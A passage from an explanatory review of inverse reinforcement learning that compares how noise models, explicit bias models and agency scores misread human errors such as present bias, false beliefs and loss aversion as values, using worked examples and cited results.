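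By using tasks with known goals, a researcher can avoid relying on Mara's opinion of her evenings. The researcher could pay her for a dull task and let her choose between less money today and more tomorrow, then repeat the offer with both payments delayed by a month. If she halves the value of the later payment only when the alternative is immediate, that supports the present-bias explanation of her television watching. If she doesn't, her late nights look more like a preference. The test still assumes that she treats money and sleep alike, but the researcher can check part of that assumption by trying other rewards, such as food or free time.

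## How much a wrong error model costs

No observer will have an exactly correct model of human error, so it matters how much flaws in the model distort the inferred values. If small flaws cause only small mistakes about values, researchers can improve their models step by step and expect better inferences along the way. Otherwise, a model could predict a person's behavior almost perfectly and still lead an assistant to work against them.

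### Which departures each model tolerates

In their 2023 framework, Skalse and Abate call the observer's assumed planner f robust to the person's actual planner g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) always means that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent

R₂ is the person's true reward function, and R₁ is any reward function the observer could infer. The planner f must also be able to produce every policy that g produces and must lead to an equivalent reward function when it is correct.

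Skalse and Abate treat two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stricter test, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows when each standard model guarantees a correct result.

| Assumed model | Right best policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the person takes the best action most often in every situation | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
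| Maximal causal entropy | Under some departures that have no simple description | Only if nothing but the weight on randomness is wrong |

The maximal causal entropy model is like the Boltzmann model, except that the person also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably and considers future bonuses when planning. The weight on randomness sets the size of the bonus.

In symbols, the Boltzmann model finds the right best policies if

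argmax_a π(a | s) = argmax_a Q*(s, a) in every situation s

Here π is the person's actual policy, Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and argmax gives the actions with the highest value. Mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as each is rarer than the best action. This is a much weaker assumption than optimality.

Suppose someone likes cake best, then fruit, then cheese, but chooses them 60, 10 and 30 percent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise correctly infers that cake comes first but wrongly ranks cheese above fruit. If the cake sells out, an assistant relying on that ranking would order cheese instead of fruit. If Mara values sleep more than television, her evenings do not meet even the weaker condition.

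### Why a wrong β is usually harmless

Suppose a person's true β is 2. Tea is worth 1 unit more to them than coffee, and coffee is worth 2 more than juice. An observer who assumes that β is 4 will infer gaps half as large, because both explanations give the same log-odds:

True: 2 · 1 = 2 for tea over coffee, and 2 · 2 = 4 for coffee over juice

Inferred: 4 · 0.5 = 2 for tea over coffee, and 4 · 1 = 4 for coffee over juice

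Every utility shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of drinks doesn't change. The rankings of gambles and long-term plans don't change either, because averages and sums of utilities shrink by that factor too.

This result holds only if a single positive β fits all the person's choices, which may not be true of Mara. The scale matters too if an assistant has to weigh her wishes against someone else's. The result also assumes unlimited data. With only a few choices, an observer who sets β too high will treat each slip as strong evidence, which fits the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

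Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss from a wrong β by a different standard. They count randomness as valuable in itself, as the maximal causal entropy model does, so a policy loses value if it is too random or not random enough. In the notation used here, their bound is

loss ≤ C · (true β / assumed β − 1)²

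C depends on the reward function and the environments. The squared term is 0.01 if the true β is 10 percent higher than the assumed one, and 0.04 if it is 20 percent higher. More demonstrations do not remove the resulting loss. An assistant that takes the best action under the rescaled reward function avoids this loss, but only by ignoring the value of randomness.

The bound also covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal. But it requires that some reward function close to the true one explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment studied, and a strongly present-biased person may not meet that condition.

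### Almost the right discount factor

In 2023, Skalse and Abate also proved that an observer must have exactly the right discount factor and model of what each action leads to in order to be sure of identifying the best policies. A year later they showed that being nearly right about these need not give a nearly right answer, contrary to what they had presumed.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

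For example, an action might bring a reward x now and a reward y one step later, while doing nothing brings 0. From the person's choices, the observer infers that the action is worth 1, so x + γ · y = 1. The person's discount factor γ is 0.99, but the observer assumes 0.98. One solution is x = 9,801 and y = −10,000, since 9,801 − 9,800 = 1. At the person's real discount factor, these rewards make the action worth 9,801 − 9,900 = −99, so the observer's reward function ranks it below doing nothing, even though the person prefers it.

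The mistake stays hidden while nothing changes, because an assistant with the same wrong discount factor would recommend what the person already does. If both rewards arrived at once, it would value the action at −199 and advise against it. Even an observer with the right discount factor could make this second mistake, since it can infer only the combined value of x and y from the choices. According to Villin and colleagues, demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve such ambiguities when the model of the person is right.

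A slightly wrong belief about chance causes the same problem. Suppose the observer thinks a coin is fair and infers rewards of 10,000 for heads and −9,998 for tails, which makes the bet worth 1 on average. If the coin actually lands heads 49 percent of the time, those rewards make the bet worth about −199.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who picks A over B 50.1 percent of the time prefers A, but a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inference. This reversal can matter, because someone who chooses almost evenly may care a great deal and choose very carelessly, rather than be indifferent. The same problem affects every model in which small changes in reward lead to small changes in behaviour.

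These results are a serious concern for inferring human values, because published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely. However, the results are worst cases, so they show that an observer could go badly wrong but not how often that would happen.

### Knowing the bias is not always enough

Even the right error model does not always solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies naive, sophisticated and resolute people whose discounting makes them time-inconsistent. Resolute people stick to their original plan. For all three types, the paper proves that even unlimited data and a correct model can still leave the reward function too ambiguous to determine what the person should do under ordinary exponential discounting.

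Mara's evenings show why. Let e be the value of an episode and r the value of being rested. She halves the value of anything in the future, and her evening choices imply that e − ½ · r = 1. The values used earlier, 6 for the episode and 10 for rest, satisfy this equation, but so do 1 for the episode and 0 for rest. To correct her bias, an assistant has to compare e and r at full weight. It would recommend rest under the first pair of values and the episode under the second.

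Her mornings supply a second equation. Both options are then in the future, so ½ · (r − e) = 2, and only e = 6 and r = 10 satisfy both equations. But the second equation settles the values only if setting the lock has no value of its own. If Mara sets it partly to relieve her guilt, the morning equation has another unknown. The theorem allows any step to carry its own reward, so its assumptions don't rule out this extra unknown.

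The ambiguity arises in nearly every environment if the person discounts the next step differently than the assistant would. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens if the observer also has the wrong discount function.

### Simulated people with known biases

To find out how much a wrong model costs in typical cases, a researcher needs people whose true values are known. Chan and colleagues therefore used simulations. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation for someone who plans perfectly:

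V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

For each action a, the person adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of what comes next, averages that total over the situations s′ that might follow, and takes the highest average. Chan and colleagues produced different biases by changing different parts of this equation.

| Part of the equation | Biases that result from changing it |
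|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism, and the illusion of control over chance events |
| The reward r | Loss aversion, and insensitivity to the size of large gains and losses |
| The sum of present and future reward | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| The discounting of future value | Short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting |

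The paper's main test used twenty random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states could each carry one of four reward levels, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and calculated a probability for every candidate.

Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function. An observer who ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 candidate reward functions as equally likely has a loss of ln 64, or 4.16. An observer who gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.91.

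When the observer assumed Boltzmann noise and the person had a systematic bias, the result could be worse than making no inference at all, because the observer had become confident of something false. In a gridworld, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

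In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. This was true even when the observer assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Researchers may therefore not need to settle every detail of a bias before they can use a model of it.

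The comparison put the Boltzmann model at some disadvantage, because the observer always assumed that β was 10. A lower β would have made the observer less confident, and so probably less wrong. Each simulated person also had only one bias, though real people may have several.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

An observer with the correct model can learn more from noisy people than from perfectly rational ones, and the same is true for most biases. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more in 30 steps than from perfect rationality. Moderate optimism was the most informative. These comparisons use the best setting of each bias, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

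The explanation is that behaviour reveals values only if people with different values behave differently. Mutual information measures how much an observer can learn in this way:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function θ before seeing the person's policy π, and H(θ | π) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If a rational person would follow the same policy under every candidate reward function, the observer learns nothing from seeing it, so the mutual information is zero.

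This nearly happened in a driving simulation. A driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the front car if they put enough weight on speed.

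With four equally likely weights, the observer needs 2 bits to identify the right one. A manoeuvre that divides the weights into two pairs provides 1 bit. The observer's gain, converted to bits, was 1.00 from drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.81 from those who planned five, and 0.01 from those who planned seven.

This advantage depends on knowing the driver's planning horizon, which the simulation supplied exactly. An observer who assumed the driver plans well might conclude that the driver likes leaving the road. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could act short-sightedly on purpose when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Mara's bias is not deliberate, and although a well-informed observer may learn a lot from her late nights, she still loses sleep.

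### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful than Skalse and Abate. They measure the error in the human model by the relative entropy between the person's actual policy and the assumed one, and the error in the inferred values by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

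They too found that a tiny modelling error can cause a huge mistake. For any finite record of choices from a continuous range, they can construct a hypothetical person who almost matches the observer's model but whose inferred reward function is far from the true one. That person departs from the model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, which an ordinary bias is unlikely to do.

Under two further assumptions, they prove that the mistake stays in proportion:

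average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) · average relative entropy

One assumption is that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best. The other, strong log-concavity, is that the fit worsens at a rate of at least c as the parameters move away from their best values. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this rule, and they warn that relying on the bound there could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

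The bound can also be too loose to help. For a wrong discount factor, they show that the relative entropy is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁) · (1 − γ₂))

With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, this limit is 400. That is too high to be useful, because an observer who assumed the person chose actions at random would have a relative entropy of at most ln 4, or 1.4. With discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51, the limit is 0.33. The guarantee is most useful for people who give little weight to the distant future.

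Their experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred reward rose no faster than the error in the model. The same was true in Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the landing pad's position from the flight of a simulated pilot who misjudged the engines or was still learning.

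Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these flights and used it as the model of human behaviour. The observer's estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved as they moved its assumptions from near-perfect piloting towards this program. They could check the estimate because they knew where the pad was, which is rarely possible with human values.

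Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well. They also criticise the use of squared distance, because it can place a reward function far from its double, which ranks all policies in the same order, and a tiny reward function close to its negative, which ranks them in the opposite order. The choice of measure also explains why a wrong β counts as an error for Hong and colleagues but not for Skalse and Abate.

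The two papers are nevertheless compatible. Skalse and Abate ask whether any reward function could cause the observer to make a serious error, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data can identify the right one. In the discounting example, the problem came from an inferred reward of −10,000. If the observer knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, the wrong discount factor could change the action's value by at most 0.01 · 10 = 0.1, which is too little to reverse the preference. Watching the person choose whether to accept y on its own would also help, because the error could then be no more than 1 percent of y.

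Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible reward functions may remove some of their worst cases, provided that the true one stays on the list. Ensuring this is easy when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad. It is much harder when the list has to cover everything Mara might care about, and leaving out one of her values would create a new error.

### What this implies for agency scores

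There is no comparable theorem or simulation for agency-based inference, so nobody knows which departures it tolerates. The existing results do carry over to MEG, which in effect fits a noise model with β left free. A wrong β is therefore not a problem, but MEG should be as sensitive as other noise models to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions do.

Kosoy's formula has no β and assumes no particular pattern of mistakes, so Skalse and Abate's definition does not apply to it directly. A comparable theorem would have to specify the planners for which the highest-scoring goal is equivalent to the person's true goal.

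Her penalty for complicated goals might prevent some of the worst cases. In the discounting example, rewards of 1 now and 0 later explain the choices as well as 9,801 and −10,000 do, and they are simpler, so the formula would favour them. Skalse and Abate similarly suggest that simplicity could protect an observer if the true reward function is likely to be simple. But some people do accept a large loss now for a large gain later, as when they train for years to enter a profession, and the simpler explanation of their choices could be wrong.

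An agency score also doesn't use knowledge about the type of bias, which was so useful in the simulations by Chan and colleagues. The score depends on what the person achieves, and a strongly biased person may do worse at their true goal than half of all possible policies. That goal would then score less than 1 bit, and another goal could easily score higher.

Researchers could test this in the same random environments. With two actions in each of ten states, there are only 1,024 (2¹⁰) policies that always take the same action in the same state. They could count how many of these policies do at least as well as a simulated optimist under each of the 64 reward functions, then check whether the true reward function scores highest.

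## Which errors each approach reads as values

The damage done by a wrong error model depends on which error the person makes, so we compare the three approaches one error at a time. Here the noise model is the Boltzmann formula with a single β, and the explicit model has a term for the error in question. The agency score has two versions. The simple one compares a person with coin tosses, and Kosoy's compares them with random short programs. We have to work out from the definitions what would score well under either version.

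### Present bias

In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a procrastinator who has nine days to write a paper. The paper takes one day of tedious work, and finishing early is slightly better, but she relaxes for eight days and works on the last. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all.

Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her choices, one that allowed only for noise and one that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After she had waited six days, the noise model assigned a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than avoiding a day's work. When she finished the paper on the ninth day, that probability returned to roughly its starting point, because the model could explain the whole sequence only if her choices were very noisy. The model with discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring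 about the paper.

Present bias can also make someone appear to value a thing they have no use for. In an example by Skalse and Abate, joining a gym is worth −1, a workout is worth −16, and its benefits, which come one step later, are worth 30. Without discounting, joining and working out is worth 13, but the person divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. At home, joining and then working out is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person joins. At the gym, the workout is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A noise model fitted to years of unused memberships would imply that the person enjoys being a member.

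The simple agency score does no better with the procrastinator. Suppose a random policy tosses a coin each day to decide whether to work, until the paper is done. It finishes the paper with probability 511/512, and never later than she does. She therefore scores 0.003 bits for the goal of finishing as early as possible, but 9 bits for the goal of finishing as late as possible. Under Kosoy's version, she would score almost nothing for either goal, because "work on the last day" is a very short program.

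### False beliefs

Suppose someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, then walks home. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, an observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. By the same reasoning, the observer would infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords wants to reset them. A person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want one of its side effects. Each explanation implies a different value.

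A researcher can use an explicit model to compare these explanations if the model includes them. The model can also include mistaken beliefs about what actions do. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Gong and Zhang proposed a method in 2020 that infers such beliefs together with the reward function from people's stated preferences.

But actions alone may not reveal that a belief is distorted. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for people who learn from experience which of several options works best. Suppose a patient tries two painkillers that work on 80 and 40 percent of days, but fails to notice half of the good days. This patient behaves exactly like an attentive one whose painkillers work on 40 and 20 percent of days. An observer who sees only which painkiller the patient takes can do no better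 than guess between the two explanations, however long they watch. The observer therefore can't tell whether the patient needs a diary to keep track of good days or a better painkiller.

The proof assumes that the patient chooses by drawing a plausible success rate for each painkiller from their current beliefs and taking the painkiller with the highest rate. It also assumes that the observer does not know how well the painkillers really work. An observer who knew this could rule out the second explanation.

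Confirmation bias is easier to expose. A patient who is convinced that a painkiller works may explain away the days when it does not, and Biechy and colleagues prove that such a patient has some chance of staying with the worse painkiller forever. An observer using a noise model would interpret this persistence as a preference. To test for the bias, an observer could make the painkiller fail many days in a row. An unbiased patient gives it up, but a biased one who was confident enough at the start keeps taking it. The observer can calculate in advance how many failures are enough.

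But the test leaves the patient in pain. It also doesn't work on the patient who overlooks good days, because that patient notices every failure, as an attentive patient does. Nobody has established whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias.

If an agency score counts only actual results, someone who takes an ineffective drug scores nothing for wanting to recover, because every policy leads to the same recovery. ADAM can do better because it searches for a prior as well as a goal, and taking the drug serves the goal of recovery if the prior includes the belief that the drug works. Describing that belief then counts against the explanation, and the observer can still infer only the product of belief and value, as with Ana and Ben.

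### Short lookahead

Under a noise model, a short-sighted person seems to value a nearby reward almost as much as a distant one, as in the gridworld of Chan and colleagues. Models of limited search avoid this mistake in mazes, where they can identify the gem a player wants even after the player has put it out of reach.

An assistant that plans further ahead than a person may need to know preferences that the person's choices don't reveal. Skalse and Abate's theorem about discounting also covers short lookahead, which amounts to giving full weight to the next few steps and none to later ones. Suppose a diner chooses between two restaurants by how pleasant the walk is, and thinks about food only when the menu arrives. An assistant planning the whole evening would need to know which restaurant has better food, but the diner's orders show only which dish they like best at each one, because food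 never affected where they went.

This may be the error the agency score handles best. Suppose a player gets the gem they want in 12 of 20 mazes and wastes a key in the other eight, while a random policy gets it 10 percent of the time. The player still scores about 24 bits for wanting that gem. The wasted keys lower the score but do not favour another simple goal, since they happen wherever a maze demands more foresight than the player has. But the observer would learn nothing from one failed attempt, because every policy does at least as well as a player who never reaches the gem.

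An observer can also miss a long plan. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99 percent of the time. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details about the plan may predict less well, so an observer who picks the more accurate model could infer the wrong value.

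### Options the person did not know of

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) begins with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. The shop also has a cheaper pack with more peanuts. An observer who assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

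Freedman and colleagues classify the mistakes an observer can make in listing the options a person had. They sort these mistakes by whether the best option was available to the person, and by whether the list omits options the person had, includes options the person didn't have, or does both. They set aside cases in which the person picks something that is not on the list, because the observer would then notice the mistake.

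The experiments tested these mistakes in four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person showed the observer the best route available to them. The observer knew how much the person wanted to reach the far corner, but not how they felt about lava or extra steps. It then inferred the person's reward function twice, once with the right list of available routes and once with a wrong one. Regret is how much worse a robot does, by the person's true reward function, if it acts on the second inference instead of the first. The table gives the average regret over 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

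| Was the best route open to the person? | The observer's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Some routes missing, others added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so a wrong list often made no difference. The observer tended to be overconfident when the list was too short, and underconfident when it was too long and the best route was open to the person.

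The averages are near zero because opposite mistakes offset each other. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, X and Y. If assuming X when the true list is Y gives a regret of 3, then assuming Y when the true list is X gives a regret of −3. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore exactly zero if both mistakes are equally likely. Regret can be negative because a wrong list may happen to make the observer more confident of the person's true values than the right list would.

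The worst results came when the best route was not open to the person and the observer's list both left out routes the person could take and included routes they couldn't. Regret then reached 24.7, compared with a maximum of 1.6 when the list had extra routes but none missing. In one case, the person had only two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. That route was the longest on the observer's list and crossed the most lava, so the observer inferred that the person liked lava and long walks. Such a complete reversal requires the chosen route to be the worst on the observer's list. This can't happen when the list includes every route the person could have chosen, because the ones they rejected are worse.

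Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that observers err towards long lists, but a longer list can also reverse the inference. Their shopper noticed only one pack and so rejected nothing, yet adding the cheaper pack to the list reverses the inference. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" can mean "end". The observer's list also contained a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and this addition led to a regret of 0.67. Asking people what they considered, which Freedman and colleagues also propose, might help more than a longer list. Most of the paper's lists were random, so the averages do not show how often real blind spots cause reversals.

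An explicit model can include what the person knew. The planner built by Evans and colleagues can represent a diner who doubts that the nearer donut store is open, and some of their participants explained Alice's walk in the same way. But a shopper who doesn't notice the cheaper peanuts makes the same purchase as one who prefers the flashy pack. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to see what the shopper does after someone points out the cheaper pack.

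The agency score has a similar problem, because the observer must decide which policies were possible. If the shopper buys the flashy pack on all ten trips, any policy that can buy either pack does at least as well at getting value for money, so that goal scores zero. The goal "buy flashy packaging" scores 10 bits when the random policies choose between the packs by coin toss. If the random policies can buy only what the shopper noticed, both goals score zero.

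### Loss aversion and framing

Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing €10 or winning €15, which is worth €2.50 on average. If losses count double for them, the gamble is worth ½ · (−20) + ½ · 15 = −2.5, which explains the refusal. An ordinary noise model has no separate weight for losses, so it can explain the refusal only as a slip or by assuming that extra money quickly becomes less valuable to the person. With a common utility function for money, u(x) = 1 − exp(−a · x), the second explanation requires a to be at least 0.033. The person would then also refuse an even chance of losing €22 or winning €1 million, which hardly anyone would do.

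An explicit model avoids this absurdity by estimating how much more heavily a person weighs losses than gains. An assistant still has to decide whether to respect that difference or correct for it, and economists disagree about whether loss aversion is an error.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors". The mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25 pays 10 percent of $25 for certain, so anyone who does the arithmetic knows it is worth $2.50. People valued both in the same odd ways, and showed apparent loss aversion even where they could not lose anything. Those with stronger anomalies in the mirrors also had stronger ones in the lotteries. Oprea interprets much of this behaviour as mistakes in handling complexity.

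Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the similarity to the 75 percent of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. Those participants valued a plainly better option below a worse one five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea replied that Banki and colleagues' main claim depends on a decision they made in the analysis. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that the experiments support loss aversion, that complexity helps to explain it, and that people's preferences about risk are partly irrational.

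Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, examined the methods that economists use to settle such disputes, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They studied reluctance to take small gambles and a related tendency to switch from one gamble to another when the chance of winning each shrinks by the same factor. A comparison with riskless tasks, like Oprea's, implied that both patterns were errors. Asking people how confident they were implied that not showing the patterns was the error. Checking whether people had misunderstood the gambles gave no reason to call the patterns errors.

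When participants understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk, the patterns became much weaker in those tasks but remained strong in the real gambles. This weakens the case that the patterns are mistakes, but it does not prove that they are preferences, because the check for misunderstandings also missed many clear errors in the riskless tasks.

Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, study German workers who use the normal retirement age as a reference point in deciding when to retire. Whether using that reference point is a bias is disputed, and the answer determines which effects of a reform count towards people's welfare.

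Framing can change people's choices even when the outcomes are identical, which raises the same question. Suppose a shop charges €5 more for paying by card. A customer pays cash on nine of ten visits when the sign reads "card surcharge", but on three of ten when it reads "cash discount". A noise model that ignores the wording pools these into 12 cash payments out of 20 and implies that the customer cares little about €5. An explicit error model can measure the effect of the sign, but that doesn't settle whether the effect is an error, because the customer may resent surcharges.

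In both cases, the simple agency score is higher for the bias than for the financial goal. Someone who refuses ten favourable gambles scores 10 bits for avoiding losses and none for making money. The customer scores 2.0 bits for saving €5 and 7.4 bits for paying cash only when there is a surcharge.

### Habit and addiction

Under a noise model, a smoker who wants to quit appears to care more about smoking than about health. A model with present bias can instead attribute the smoking to temptation. But the smoker may also light up after coffee out of habit, without any craving. If the model leaves out habit, the observer has to attribute those cigarettes to a taste or temptation that the smoker does not have.

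Including habit creates a different problem, because the same behaviour can then fit different values. In the version of the Boltzmann formula that starts from a habit, the odds of an act are its odds under the habit multiplied by exp(β · the gap in value). Someone who smokes after 95 percent of their coffees has odds of 19 to 1. If the habit alone gives 19 to 1, they are indifferent to the cigarette. If it gives 99 to 1, they dislike it, and if it gives even odds, they like it a lot. By the same calculation, an observer who attributes too much to habit would conclude that someone who loves their morning tea would not miss it. Watching people where the habit doesn't operate, such as on holiday, could help to separate habit from value.

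Kosoy's version of the agency score treats habit and addiction very differently. A short program can produce a habit like smoking after coffee, so the habit is hardly evidence of any goal. But an addict may find a dealer in a strange city, hide the cost from their family and invent excuses at work. No short program could do all that, so getting the drug would score highly as a goal. If the addict is also trying to quit, the goal they pursue more skilfully scores higher, and it may not be the one they endorse.

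### Deference to social pressure

Suppose someone orders wine at nine of ten dinners with colleagues but at only one of ten dinners alone. A noise model fitted to the dinners with colleagues implies a strong taste for wine, and one fitted to all twenty dinners implies indifference. Both conclusions are wrong if the person dislikes wine and drinks it to fit in.

An explicit model with a term for the presence of colleagues estimates that they raise the value of wine by 2 · ln(9)/β, or 4.39/β. The estimate is the same whether the person gives in to pressure, enjoys sharing a bottle or sincerely wants to be part of the group. If the observer labels the whole increase as pressure, an assistant might order water for someone who would have enjoyed the wine.

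The simple agency score gives 12.3 bits to the goal "wine in company, no wine alone", but only 0.8 bits each to the goals of drinking wine and avoiding it. It therefore counts conformity as a value unless that goal takes over 11.5 bits more to describe than the other two. In Kosoy's version, following the rule gets a low score because the rule is so short.

### When repetition misleads a noise model

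A noise model misreads the repeated errors in most of these cases, but a repeated error doesn't always reverse the inferred preference. In a choice between two options, it does so only if it leads the person to choose the wrong option more than half the time. A noise model would correctly imply that a smoker who resists most cigarettes prefers not to smoke, though it might badly underestimate how strongly. Likewise, the patient who overlooks half the good days still comes to prefer the better painkiller.

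A noise model can also miss a real value, because it treats rare choices as errors. Someone who usually orders curry and occasionally orders fish may like variety.

### Real values excused as errors

Explicit models are more prone to this second mistake because they can treat even a person's usual behavior as error. For the first eight days, someone with no interest in writing the paper acts exactly like Steinhardt and Evans's procrastinator. The model with discounting never assigned a probability close to 1 to the procrastinator not caring, and it would assign the same probabilities to the uninterested person over those days. An assistant that relied on this model might keep sending reminders about a paper its user had decided not to write.

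The demonstration by Evans and colleagues has the same weakness. Their model inferred that a diner who ate two donut meals and one cafe meal probably preferred the cafe. If the diner just likes donuts, the model has wrongly attributed the donut meals to error, and a simple count of meals would have found the true preference.

Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to discard a genuine preference than to miss an error. When economists combine several tests, one test may catch an error that another missed, but a preference that one test wrongly discards stays discarded. They also want strong proof before anyone overrules a free choice. If someone understood their options and chose the best by their own standards, Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever show that the person should have had different standards. By that argument, an observer may correct Mara's belief about how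 long an episode lasts, but would need more than evidence to overrule her evening preference for television.

The risk also applies to what people say. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns of paternalism if a language model decides what is true despite people's explicit feedback.

### Whether biases are more complex than values

An agency score relies on biases being harder to describe than values. Soto suggested that they are, because biases do not correspond to anything in physical reality. A day later, Soto (2022) worried in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that people's biases might be too many and too systematic for even a very capable method to separate from what people broadly agree on.

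Scattered mistakes support the original suggestion. Suppose a shopper wants the cheaper of two packs, picks it 90 times out of 100 and makes ten unrelated mistakes. The goal of buying the cheaper pack scores 55.9 bits relative to coin tosses. Adding the ten mistakes to the goal as exceptions raises the score to 100, a gain of 44.1 bits. But there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten exceptions from 100 choices, so specifying the right ones takes 44.0 bits, and specifying that there are ten takes a few more. The exceptions therefore take more bits to specify than they add to the score, so the simpler goal is correctly preferred.

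A tendency to take whatever is nearest has the opposite effect. Suppose another shopper also wants the cheaper pack but always grabs the nearer one, which is cheaper 60 times out of 100. "Buy the nearer pack" outscores "buy the cheaper pack" by 100 bits to 5.1, although the two descriptions are about equally long. The shopper may value convenience, but the scores would be the same if they regretted every purchase.

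In Kosoy's version, "take the nearer pack" is a short program, so on its own it scores almost nothing. A simple bias can still become part of the inferred goal if the person pursues the rest of that goal skilfully, as late television did in the example where Mara gave up afternoon coffee. This can happen even if the bias appears only in some situations, because a condition such as "at night" or "in company" adds only a few bits of complexity.

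### The errors side by side

In the table, E marks a result from an experiment or simulation, T a theorem, and R reasoning from the definitions, often with invented numbers. The entries for the explicit model apply when it includes the error in question. If it leaves the error out, it can make much the same mistake as the noise model.

| Error | Noise model | Explicit model | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|
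| Present bias | The procrastinator does not care about the paper (E) | Stays open to the possibility that she cares (E), but may not determine the best long-term plan (T) | She wants to finish late, or has no clear goal (R) |
| False belief about facts | The person who walked to a closed cafe wanted a walk (R) | Finds explanations that people also find natural (E), but actions alone may not reveal the distortion (T) | At best, the product of belief and value (R) |
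| False belief about what actions do | A wrong reward function (E) | The right reward function, if tasks with known goals have revealed the belief (E) | At best, the product of belief and value (R) |
| Short lookahead | The nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one (E) | The right goal in simple mazes (E), but perhaps not the best long-term plan (T) | The right goal, if the person reaches it often enough (R) |
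| Unknown options | The shopper likes flashy packaging (R); some wrong lists reverse the inference (E), while others do no harm on average (T) | The right preference, if the observer knows what the shopper noticed (R) | The shopper likes flashy packaging, unless the random policies exclude unnoticed options (R) |
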